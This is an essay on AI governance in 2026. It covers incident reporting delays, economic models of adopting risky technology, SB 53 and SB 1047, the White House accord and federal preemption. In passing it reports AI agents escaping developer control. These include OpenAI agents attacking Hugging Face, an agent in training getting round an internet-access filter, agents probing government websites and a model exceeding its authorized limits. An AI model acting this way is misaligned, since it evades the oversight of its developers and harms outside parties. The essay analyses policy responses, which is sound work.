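OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which is one measure of how long the first two steps can take. In "When AI Builds Itself" (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. On that trend, 84 days is about 0.7 of a doubling, so the best systems could have been handling tasks about 60 percent longer when the government heard about the breach than when it happened.

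The comparison shows that officials may be reacting to systems that newer ones have already surpassed, but not that they reacted too late. The doubling time measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, and danger may not grow at the same rate. It also describes progress from one model to the next. The agent in the Medicare portal did not become 60 percent more capable in the time OpenAI took to find out about the breach. And no one knows *T* for a catastrophe that has never happened. The breach did minor damage, so the delay did little harm.

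The condition still helps identify the slow step. California's deadline for reporting most incidents is 15 days, and New York's will be three. Cutting 12 days from reporting matters much less than detecting incidents sooner, since OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn about the Medicare breach.

*T* may be close to zero for the local system. Nobody can recall the copies, so the point of no return may come within hours of publication, before anyone has seen a sign of danger. Reporting rules could then help people defend against the copies, but only a decision before publication could prevent the copies from spreading.

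### Two economic models of waiting

Economists have studied whether society should adopt a risky technology slowly while learning about its danger. Two models of AI adoption give nearly opposite results because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy where each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and an industry that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Let μ be the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. As time passes without a disaster, people become more optimistic, and μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If μ starts at 10 percent and a coming disaster would take five years on average to arrive, μ falls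 to about 1.5 percent after ten years without one.

An industry should adopt the technology once its gain this year exceeds μλη times the total loss from being stuck with it, where η is the probability that it can't switch back. To continue the invented example, if η is one-half and being stuck would cost $500 billion, the industry should at first adopt only if it would gain more than $5 billion a year. After ten years without a disaster, a gain of about $740 million is enough if the possible loss hasn't changed. The industries with the least potential for harm should therefore adopt first. Adoption should start slowly and usually accelerate only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

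Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage from a technology is large, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if the benefits are growing quickly, a short delay gives up only a small part of them. Private firms adopt too fast in this model because they don't bear all the harm. If officials cannot tax each industry separately, banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low can still help.

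Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that waiting alone may reveal nothing about AI's harms. In this model, people discover a harm only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to discover it by the next period. A small trial is therefore a poor way to learn about harms, and wide adoption can be best even for a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good at first.

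The table gives the best first step in a two-period version of Gans's model with invented numbers. Each unit of use brings a benefit of 1 per period. If AI is harmful, each unit also does damage of 5. The planner values the second period at 90 percent of the first.

| Probability that AI is harmful | Best first step if adoption is reversible | Best first step if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
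| 10% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| 20% | Adopt fully | Adopt halfway |
| 30% | Adopt fully | Don't adopt |
| 40% | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |

If the chance that AI is harmful is 30 percent, full adoption loses 0.5 on average in the first period. But it reveals whether AI is harmful, and the 70 percent chance that it is safe is worth 0.63 in the second period. If adoption can't be undone, the planner learns the same thing but can't stop the harm, so full adoption is no longer worthwhile.

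Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning", because it implies that people could discover the harm without using the technology. Each assumption fits some AI risks. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful advice about viruses, but no laboratory test would have shown how millions of lonely people would respond to chatbots.

Neither model fits an existential catastrophe well. Gans mostly considers harms such as misinformation and job losses, from which society recovers. Acemoglu and Lensman note that how they add up benefits and damage may not hold for existential risk. In both models, a technology that nobody adopts does no damage. That would be false in Byrnes's scenario, and it was false on a small scale when OpenAI's unreleased model attacked Hugging Face. A change of design would also undo some of the learning, so it would be a mistake to apply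 the 1.5 percent figure to a new kind of system after ten quiet years with language models.

A regulator may not know which account of learning is right, and developers may have reasons to hide what they know. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy with the best guaranteed result however the learning happens. That policy can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experimentation. They compare it to the regulatory sandboxes in which financial companies try out products under supervision. Officials who apply it to AI would have to decide what to limit, because a cap on the number of customers would contain a faulty banking product but not an agent that can escape from a test.

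### Replies to the argument

The first premise, that these tools act only after harm, is too broad. A whistleblower can describe a danger before anything happens, and a developer must publish its safety framework whether or not it has had an accident. Liability also works partly by making developers careful in advance, and Weil's proposal would strengthen that effect by making them pay for the risk of disasters too large for them to compensate. Incident reporting and monitoring fit the premise better, though even these can prompt action after a near miss.

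But a developer whose expectations have changed can still release a dangerous model. SB 53 does not itself forbid this, and liability adds little pressure once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the third premise. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that many steps lie between a new ability and its effects on society. Companies have to turn models into products, customers have to learn to use them, and institutions have to change their procedures. Each step gives people a chance to notice a problem and respond. In their view, outside limits such as laws, physical resources and other people's defenses would also hold back a system that improved its own design.

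*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by members of Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, answers that the most aggressive users set the pace, not cautious hospitals and courts. The group expects these users to include the AI companies themselves, which can use a new system for research long before the public sees it. It agrees that progress will be continuous but finds little comfort in this, because continuous progress can still be dangerously fast.

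The Hugging Face breach supports part of each position. The model chiefly responsible had not been released, so the harm came before deployment in the usual sense. Yet Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the attack without help, which is the kind of outside limit Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. The breach is also evidence that present systems can fail visibly and well short of catastrophe, but a more capable system might hide its failures better, and a different design might fail in ways nobody was looking for.

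Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on resilience, which means limiting the damage from events that nobody predicted and recovering quickly. Resilience makes *T* longer in the time test. A hospital that can work from paper records has days to deal with an attack that would otherwise endanger patients within an hour. Hospitals can take such precautions without knowing what kind of AI will attack them, so resilience is unusually likely to keep working when AI designs change. In a joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo's group add that defenders may learn to use AI too, so wider adoption could help them.

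Resilience is much less reassuring against an opponent that is better at attack than anyone is at defense. The essay quotes Narayanan and Kapoor admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems start improving themselves.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early, which risks bad rules, and waiting for better evidence, which risks serious harm. AI makes the choice harder because its abilities change quickly while studies of their effects take time. The report also warns that tests before release often fail to predict how a system will behave in use.

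A legislature can repeal a bad licensing law, though companies that benefit from it may resist, but it can't reverse an extinction. This is a reason to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is permanent, but it doesn't settle how weak the evidence can be. People can imagine a path to extinction for many technologies, and a government that restricted all of them would lose medicines and other benefits that save lives.

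With SB 53, California chose to gather evidence first. But Ziosi and others say the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that it will have to respond if AI systems automate AI research. Such automation could leave officials less time when they need it most.

A government can also create powers before it knows whether it will need them. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* for keeping as many options open as possible, because technology often changes faster than law. A legislature could, for instance, authorize an agency to order a temporary halt, fund staff who can judge when one is necessary, and require proof of a defined danger before the agency uses the power. This would shorten the "decide" step without restricting anyone in the meantime, but it would work only if officials were willing to use the power in time.

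### How people responded to the warnings of 2026

In summer 2026, agents repeatedly escaped their developers' control, though nobody died. These incidents tested whether warnings lead to action. The table counts days from July 11, when the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Days | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 | The attack is over, after Hugging Face stopped it |
| 9 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
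| 38 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 51 | Anthropic discloses a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training |
| 80 | Six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord |
| 97 | NIST and two security agencies publish voluntary practices |
| 130 | Governor Newsom recommends changes that will need legislation |

Only Hugging Face's response came before the attack ended. If the agents had done something irreversible by July 13, the other steps in the table would have been too late for that incident, although they might have prevented the next one.

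The companies moved faster than governments and gave up something of value. OpenAI reported in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) that it paused the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic reported in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties. Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, so a company without such a promise may still stop specific work when the danger is concrete.

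The problem continued after the pauses. On September 20, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported that by September 25, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

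A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though its head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

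All of these pauses were voluntary. No AI law required them, and the companies chose how much work to stop and when to restart. Outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word for what had stopped. The companies were also under intense public scrutiny. The same restraint is less likely when only the company knows about the warning, or when a competitor is about to release a better model.

Governments could compel information under existing law, and California's Attorney General announced an investigation. The new federal measures were voluntary, and President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI. Four months after the breach, neither Congress nor California had passed a law requiring a developer to stop after a similar event.

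There were also earlier warnings. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, and its agents' uploads to RubyGems came that same month, at least 41 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It is not clear how much OpenAI understood at the time, but no public pause followed. The company stopped work only after a larger incident with a well-known victim. If a society needs a warning of that size before it acts, it will act too late when small warnings are followed directly by a catastrophe.

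### What it would take to act earlier

Governments could require approval or tests before harm becomes irreversible, instead of responding to events. But any such requirement depends on knowing something about the system.

| Measure | Harm it could prevent | What officials would need to know about a new design |
|---|---|---|
| License to train | Harm during training, internal use or release | Who plans to train such a system, and which plans are dangerous |
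| Tests during training | Harm from internal use or release | Which abilities to look for, and how often |
| Approval before release | Harm from customers' use or from published weights | Whether the tests predict behavior in use |
| Restrictions agreed in advance | Harm that follows a measurable warning sign | Which measurements still track danger |

Approval before release is the most familiar measure, because governments already require it for drugs and aircraft. It would help most with the local system, whose developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and it would not apply to Byrnes's scenario, in which nobody releases anything.

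Drug law also has an earlier checkpoint. An American company must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days before it first gives an experimental drug to people. An AI equivalent would require a developer to submit its containment plan before running a new system internally with network access. Inspectors could judge much of that plan, such as whether the test computers could reach the internet, without understanding how the system learned.

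A license to train comes earliest and requires the most foresight, because officials would have to judge a system that does not exist yet. Even experts with decades of experience find it hard to write licensing rules that suit every design. American nuclear regulators wrote many of their rules around reactors cooled by ordinary water. In 2019, Congress required them to create a licensing framework for reactors of any type by the end of 2027.

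Tests during training would suit the continual learner better than a single approval, but there would be no clear point at which to stop them. Byrnes points out that such a system might fail to understand something on the day of the test and work it out later. Inspectors who tested the unreadable system could record what it did, but would have little basis for predicting what it would do with more power. A strict regulator could refuse permission in both cases until the developer produced better evidence. This would prevent the harm if the regulator knew about the system, but it would also block safe systems whose developers could not prove they were safe.

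*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) addresses the delay between discovering a risk and acting on it. Its proposal copies the bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which requires riskier banks to hold more capital. Developers would report dangerous findings about internal systems to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to groups of experts with plans ready for each kind of threat. Riskier systems would automatically face tighter controls, such as isolation from networks, slower deployment or compulsory audits. These responses would be agreed in advance, so nobody would need to negotiate them in a crisis.

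One of Mehta's measures multiplies a model's effective training computation by scores from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and its reach. If the small efficient lab's model used a hundredth of the computation of a leading model and had the same autonomy and reach, its score would be a hundredth as high. Officials could correct for the lab's more efficient method, but only if they already knew about it. Mehta would also tighten the controls immediately after a dangerous result in a capability test, which would work better if the design of AI systems changed. The plan would have to begin as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the American agencies Mehta suggests for the task has the power to demand incident reports.

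Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence through an international treaty. They suggest requiring international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, a limit low enough to cover many universities. But if Byrnes is right, a single gaming chip would be enough for superintelligence, and the treaty's inspectors would have no reason to visit its owner. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods, which might delay the discovery of a method that needs so little hardware. Byrnes thinks a ban on small experiments and published papers is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He works instead on how to make a brain-like system safe before anyone knows how to build one.

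## Whether a minimal set of rules displaces stronger ones

None of the state laws on frontier developers requires a license to train a model or approval to release one. Some critics of disclosure laws think these laws make such requirements less likely to pass, because politicians can claim to have dealt with the problem. Many supporters see the same laws as a first step.

### How a weak rule could block or help a strong one

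A modest law could satisfy voters who would otherwise demand more. It could also use up legislative time, since committees handle a limited number of bills and rarely want to reopen a subject they have just settled. Congress could include preemption in the law, barring states and localities from making or enforcing their own rules. Or legislators could shield companies from lawsuits in return for accepting the law, which would weaken an existing reason to be careful.

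A weak law can last a long time. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. In 1991, a federal court threw out most of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos because the agency had not met the act's demanding conditions. Congress did not overhaul the act until 2016.

But a modest law can also give an agency experience, produce evidence about what companies do, and create groups that want more regulation. The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, mainly punished contamination and false labels. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. The maker had not tested its safety, and no law required it to. Federal inspectors could seize the medicine only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. They recovered most of what remained. In 1938, 32 years after the first law, Congress required makers to show that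 new drugs were safe. The 1906 law had helped prepare for this requirement, but Congress adopted it only after the deaths.

A simple model can show when a weak law is worth passing. Suppose legislators would pass a strong law with probability *p* in any year, so the expected wait is 1/*p* years. With a weak law in force, the probability is *q*. The strong law would prevent *S* units of harm a year, and the weak one *W*. On average, the weak law prevents *W*/*q* units of harm before the strong one replaces it, but any added delay to the strong law allows *S*(1/*q* − 1/*p*) units of harm that the strong law would have prevented. The weak law is therefore worth passing if *W*/*S* is greater than 1 − *q*/*p*. The table assumes that *p* is 20 percent.

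| Yearly chance of a strong law once the weak one is in force | Expected wait | Share of the strong law's benefit that the weak one must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 years | None |
| 20% | 5 years | Any at all |
| 15% | 6.7 years | More than 25% |
| 10% | 10 years | More than 50% |
| 0%, because of a permanent ceiling | Forever | 100% |

In the model, every year of delay does equal harm. If a catastrophe became more likely each year, delay would do more harm and the weak law would have to provide a larger share.

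### From SB 1047 to Illinois

California's SB 1047 went well beyond disclosure. It would have required developers of the largest models to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, Mission Local reports. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the bill also placed duties on the cloud companies that provide computing power for training. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

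Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". He vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. This displacement argument would apply at least as well to SB 53, a weaker bill that he signed a year later and that also covers only very large models.

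After the veto, Newsom convened the expert group behind the 2025 California report, and Sen. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, drew on its recommendations for SB 53. Wiener's office presented the new bill as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law. Legislators weakened it before Newsom signed it, removing the provision on outside audits and limiting the duty to report stolen code to thefts that caused physical harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

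*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) links the changes to lobbying by the technology industry. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections over the previous year. Two political funds opposed to AI regulation also started before legislators dropped the audits, one belonging to Meta and the other backed by a co-founder of OpenAI.

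New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. That version would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's final version follows California's disclosure rules instead. Illinois then added mandatory audits in July 2026.

Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047, before SB 53 passed, so SB 53 could only have displaced something that California would otherwise have passed in 2025 or later. The prospect of a milder bill may have made the veto easier, but there is no direct evidence that it did. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That estimate is reasonable for audits, which SB 1047 would have started in 2026, two years before those in Illinois.

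### What changed after the Hugging Face breach

In February 2026, Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast. By September, after the breach, Mission Local reported that he, AI safety experts and the former OpenAI employee thought blocking SB 1047 had been a mistake. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

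Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. This is plausible, since the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls, and did not require an injury. But the event also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and OpenAI could have argued that the breach did not. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, told Mission Local that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and further precautions.

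On August 21, 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The Next Web calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law. But the proposal is narrow, because developers would have to monitor only for conduct that could both get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That closely matches the Hugging Face breach but wouldn't cover a model that deceives its own developer and harms no one else. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity during development, but not for audits or limits on release.

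The request fits the view that a modest law prepares the way for a stronger one, because OpenAI could propose amending an existing statute. It also fits the opposite view, because a company that expected legislators to act after the breach might propose a small amendment to prevent a large one. According to Engadget, OpenAI said that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard. That would give the company a reason to influence them early.

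SB 53 has provided less evidence for stronger rules than its supporters hoped. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The public learned of the breach through the companies involved, not through SB 53.

### Experiments on public demand

In "Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax" (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether a cheap "nudge" that would enroll households in a renewable energy plan by default could reduce support for an expensive measure, a carbon tax. In the first experiment, 70 percent of participants supported the tax when the nudge was not on offer, and 53 percent did when it was, according to Mother Jones' *Support for Climate Change Policies Is a Mile Wide* (2019). The researchers found a similar effect in all six experiments, one of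 which involved people who worked on policy.

The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem at little cost. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and participants liked the nudge just as much as before, Carnegie Mellon University reports. Explaining that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes also removed the effect.

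Support fell from 70 to 53 percent, a loss of about a quarter. If a modest AI law reduced the yearly chance of a stronger one by the same proportion, it would have to provide about a quarter of the stronger law's benefit to be worth passing. But support in a survey does not translate directly into legislation. Voters would also pay a carbon tax themselves, while AI developers would pay most of the immediate cost of an audit. Voters may therefore have less reason to prefer the weaker measure in the case of AI, though legislators who worry about losing investment may have more.

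In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programs, then measured their support for government regulation. They found that fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek strict rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. This gives an industry a reason to organize a broad pledge when it expects regulation.

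Voluntary action does not always reduce demand for legislation. The two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that when companies announced a change in their practices, public support for requiring it by law could increase, depending on people's politics. The announcement might persuade some people that the problem is real or that a law would be affordable.

### The White House accord

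Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's "'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement". According to the Associated Press report "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

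The accord comes fairly close to the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found displacement. It includes most of the best-known American developers, though not Microsoft or any Chinese company. Its members also promise outside auditors, the main addition that supporters of stricter state laws want. A company can abandon a voluntary audit when the results become inconvenient, which is a reason to require audits by law. But a legislator could now ask why the law should require something the companies have already agreed to do.

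*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model by Egorov and Harstad, finds that when companies can regulate themselves, society saves some of the cost of running a government scheme, but regulation may come later. A delay would matter more in AI than in an industry that changes more slowly.

There is little sign that the accord ended public demand for regulation. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll taken five weeks later, in which a majority said that the issue of AI and data centers had strongly influenced how they voted. But the poll question combined AI with data centers, and nobody knows what voters would have said without the accord.

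On September 4, the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws had asked for a different kind of pact, in which companies would agree on the pace of development and let outsiders verify that they kept to it. In KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the lawmakers say they do not see this as "a replacement" for government action. Hagmann and his colleagues' results suggest that saying so could help, if voters hear the qualification as well as the announcement.

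### How weak climate policies led to stronger ones

Research on climate policy gives the best-developed account of how a weak measure can help stronger ones follow. Michael Pahle and co-authors argue in "Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency" (2018) that early policies can remove barriers to later ones, including high costs, industry opposition and weak institutions. "Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy" (2015), by Jonas Meckling and co-authors, emphasizes political support more. Subsidies for renewable energy create companies and jobs that depend on it, and the companies then lobby for stricter limits on fossil fuels.

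When the EU's carbon market opened in 2005, for example, governments lacked reliable data on companies' emissions and issued more permits than companies needed. By the end of 2007, the permits for that first period were almost worthless, and the market would have looked like a failure. But companies had started to report verified emissions, and officials could use the figures to set tighter limits. In February 2023, the price passed 100 euros a tonne for the first time.

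These studies don't contradict the carbon tax experiments. The experiments measured how people reacted at one moment to an untried policy, while the climate research followed institutions and industries over decades. A weak policy could reduce support for stronger ones at first and increase it later. The historical cases are also biased, because researchers tend to study places that eventually adopted strong policies and give less attention to those that stopped at weak ones.

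Data from AI developers could similarly improve later rules, but SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests, so their reports are harder to combine than tonnes of carbon dioxide. It is also less certain than in climate policy that a lobby for stricter rules will form. California's new registry of AI auditors, and the audits that Illinois requires, may create firms that benefit from more regulation, but auditors gain from more audits, not necessarily from more demanding ones. Subsidies also helped make solar panels cheaper, which lowered the cost of stricter climate policy, while publishing a safety framework does much less to lower the cost of AI safety.

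### What three states can show

Laws in California, New York and Illinois disprove the strongest version of the displacement argument. A modest law in one state did not stop another from requiring faster reports or outside audits. SB 53 did not end lawmaking on the subject in California either. Legislators there passed two laws on AI auditors the next year, and Newsom recommended further changes in November 2026.

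The sequence can't show that SB 53 caused these developments. New York's legislature had acted first, and the final New York law copied much of California's text, so the states were not independent tests. A state could also have copied SB 1047 if Newsom had signed it. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, five days before the Hugging Face attack began, so the breach did not cause it, but other events may have contributed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change in the debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's cyber abilities that April.

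California still doesn't require audits, so its modest law may be displacing stronger rules there even as another state moves ahead. Testing this would require similar states that differed only in whether they had already passed a modest law. Utah is a weak comparison. It had no such law when its legislature rejected a bill resembling SB 53 in 2026, but it also has different politics, and the White House had opposed the bill. Three laws passed in less than a year are too few to separate the effect of the first law from everything else that changed.

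### Trading rules for protection from lawsuits

Companies may accept a new duty more readily if it comes with protection from lawsuits. California legislators removed this protection from SB 813 but did not replace it with a stronger safety rule.

In 1957, Congress expected the Price-Anderson Act to limit nuclear operators' liability for ten years, while the new industry became established. It has since extended the limit repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065. An AI company with similar liability protection would have a strong reason to defend it, even after the safety duty that justified it had become obsolete.

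The main federal AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, seems to offer a smaller bargain. According to PolicyRisk (2026), a site that summarizes legislation, it would give broad protection from lawsuits to the licensed bodies that assess developers, but not to the developers themselves. A victim could still sue over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The protection might encourage firms to become assessors, but it would also weaken the penalty for a careless assessment.

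### Federal floors and ceilings

Congress can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, which does not. In 2025 it considered barring state laws without replacing them with federal rules. A provision in that year's tax and spending bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Hung (2026) points out that it would have blocked these laws whether or not they conflicted with federal policy. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 less than three months later.

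Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws through executive action rather than a statute. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override such laws.

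Such pressure may work even if courts would reject the legal theory. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits brought by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast. But the legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025, before Trump signed the order, so it might have weakened the law anyway.

The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to introduce the bill again.

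Business groups have a reasonable argument for one national rule. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says companies face conflicting definitions and duties, which are especially expensive for small businesses. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. The argument is weaker for frontier laws, which closely resemble one another and impose their main duties on a few very large companies.

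The Great American AI Act was the first serious attempt at a combined bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. For three years, it would have barred state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards.

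Two hundred three state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Fiefia said of such a ban, "Three years is a lifetime in AI," at a December panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, is stronger than the state laws in several ways. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes yearly audits for large developers and continuous outside assessment for the largest. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Fines could reach $1 million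 per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. It would replace weaker state laws with a stronger federal one, but stop states from going further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The value of this trade-off depends on how quickly Congress would update the law, and Congress has so far passed no comprehensive AI law.

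On November 19, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, so that more protective state laws would survive. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the change. Courts or officials would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective. For example, a state law might require reports within 24 hours but cover fewer companies, making it stricter than the federal rules in one respect and weaker in another.

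Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but their roughly 56 senators will fall short of the 60 votes most Senate bills need, and Trump could veto a bill. None of the three speakers at the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

A federal ceiling would matter most if the design of AI changed. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws. A federal official could raise the threshold by rule, but apparently only Congress could lower it. A small, efficient lab that stayed below the threshold would escape the federal law, and a state that tried to cover it might first have to persuade a court that its rule did not concern "frontier AI". If the federal law were only a floor, the state could act as soon as it learned what the lab had built.
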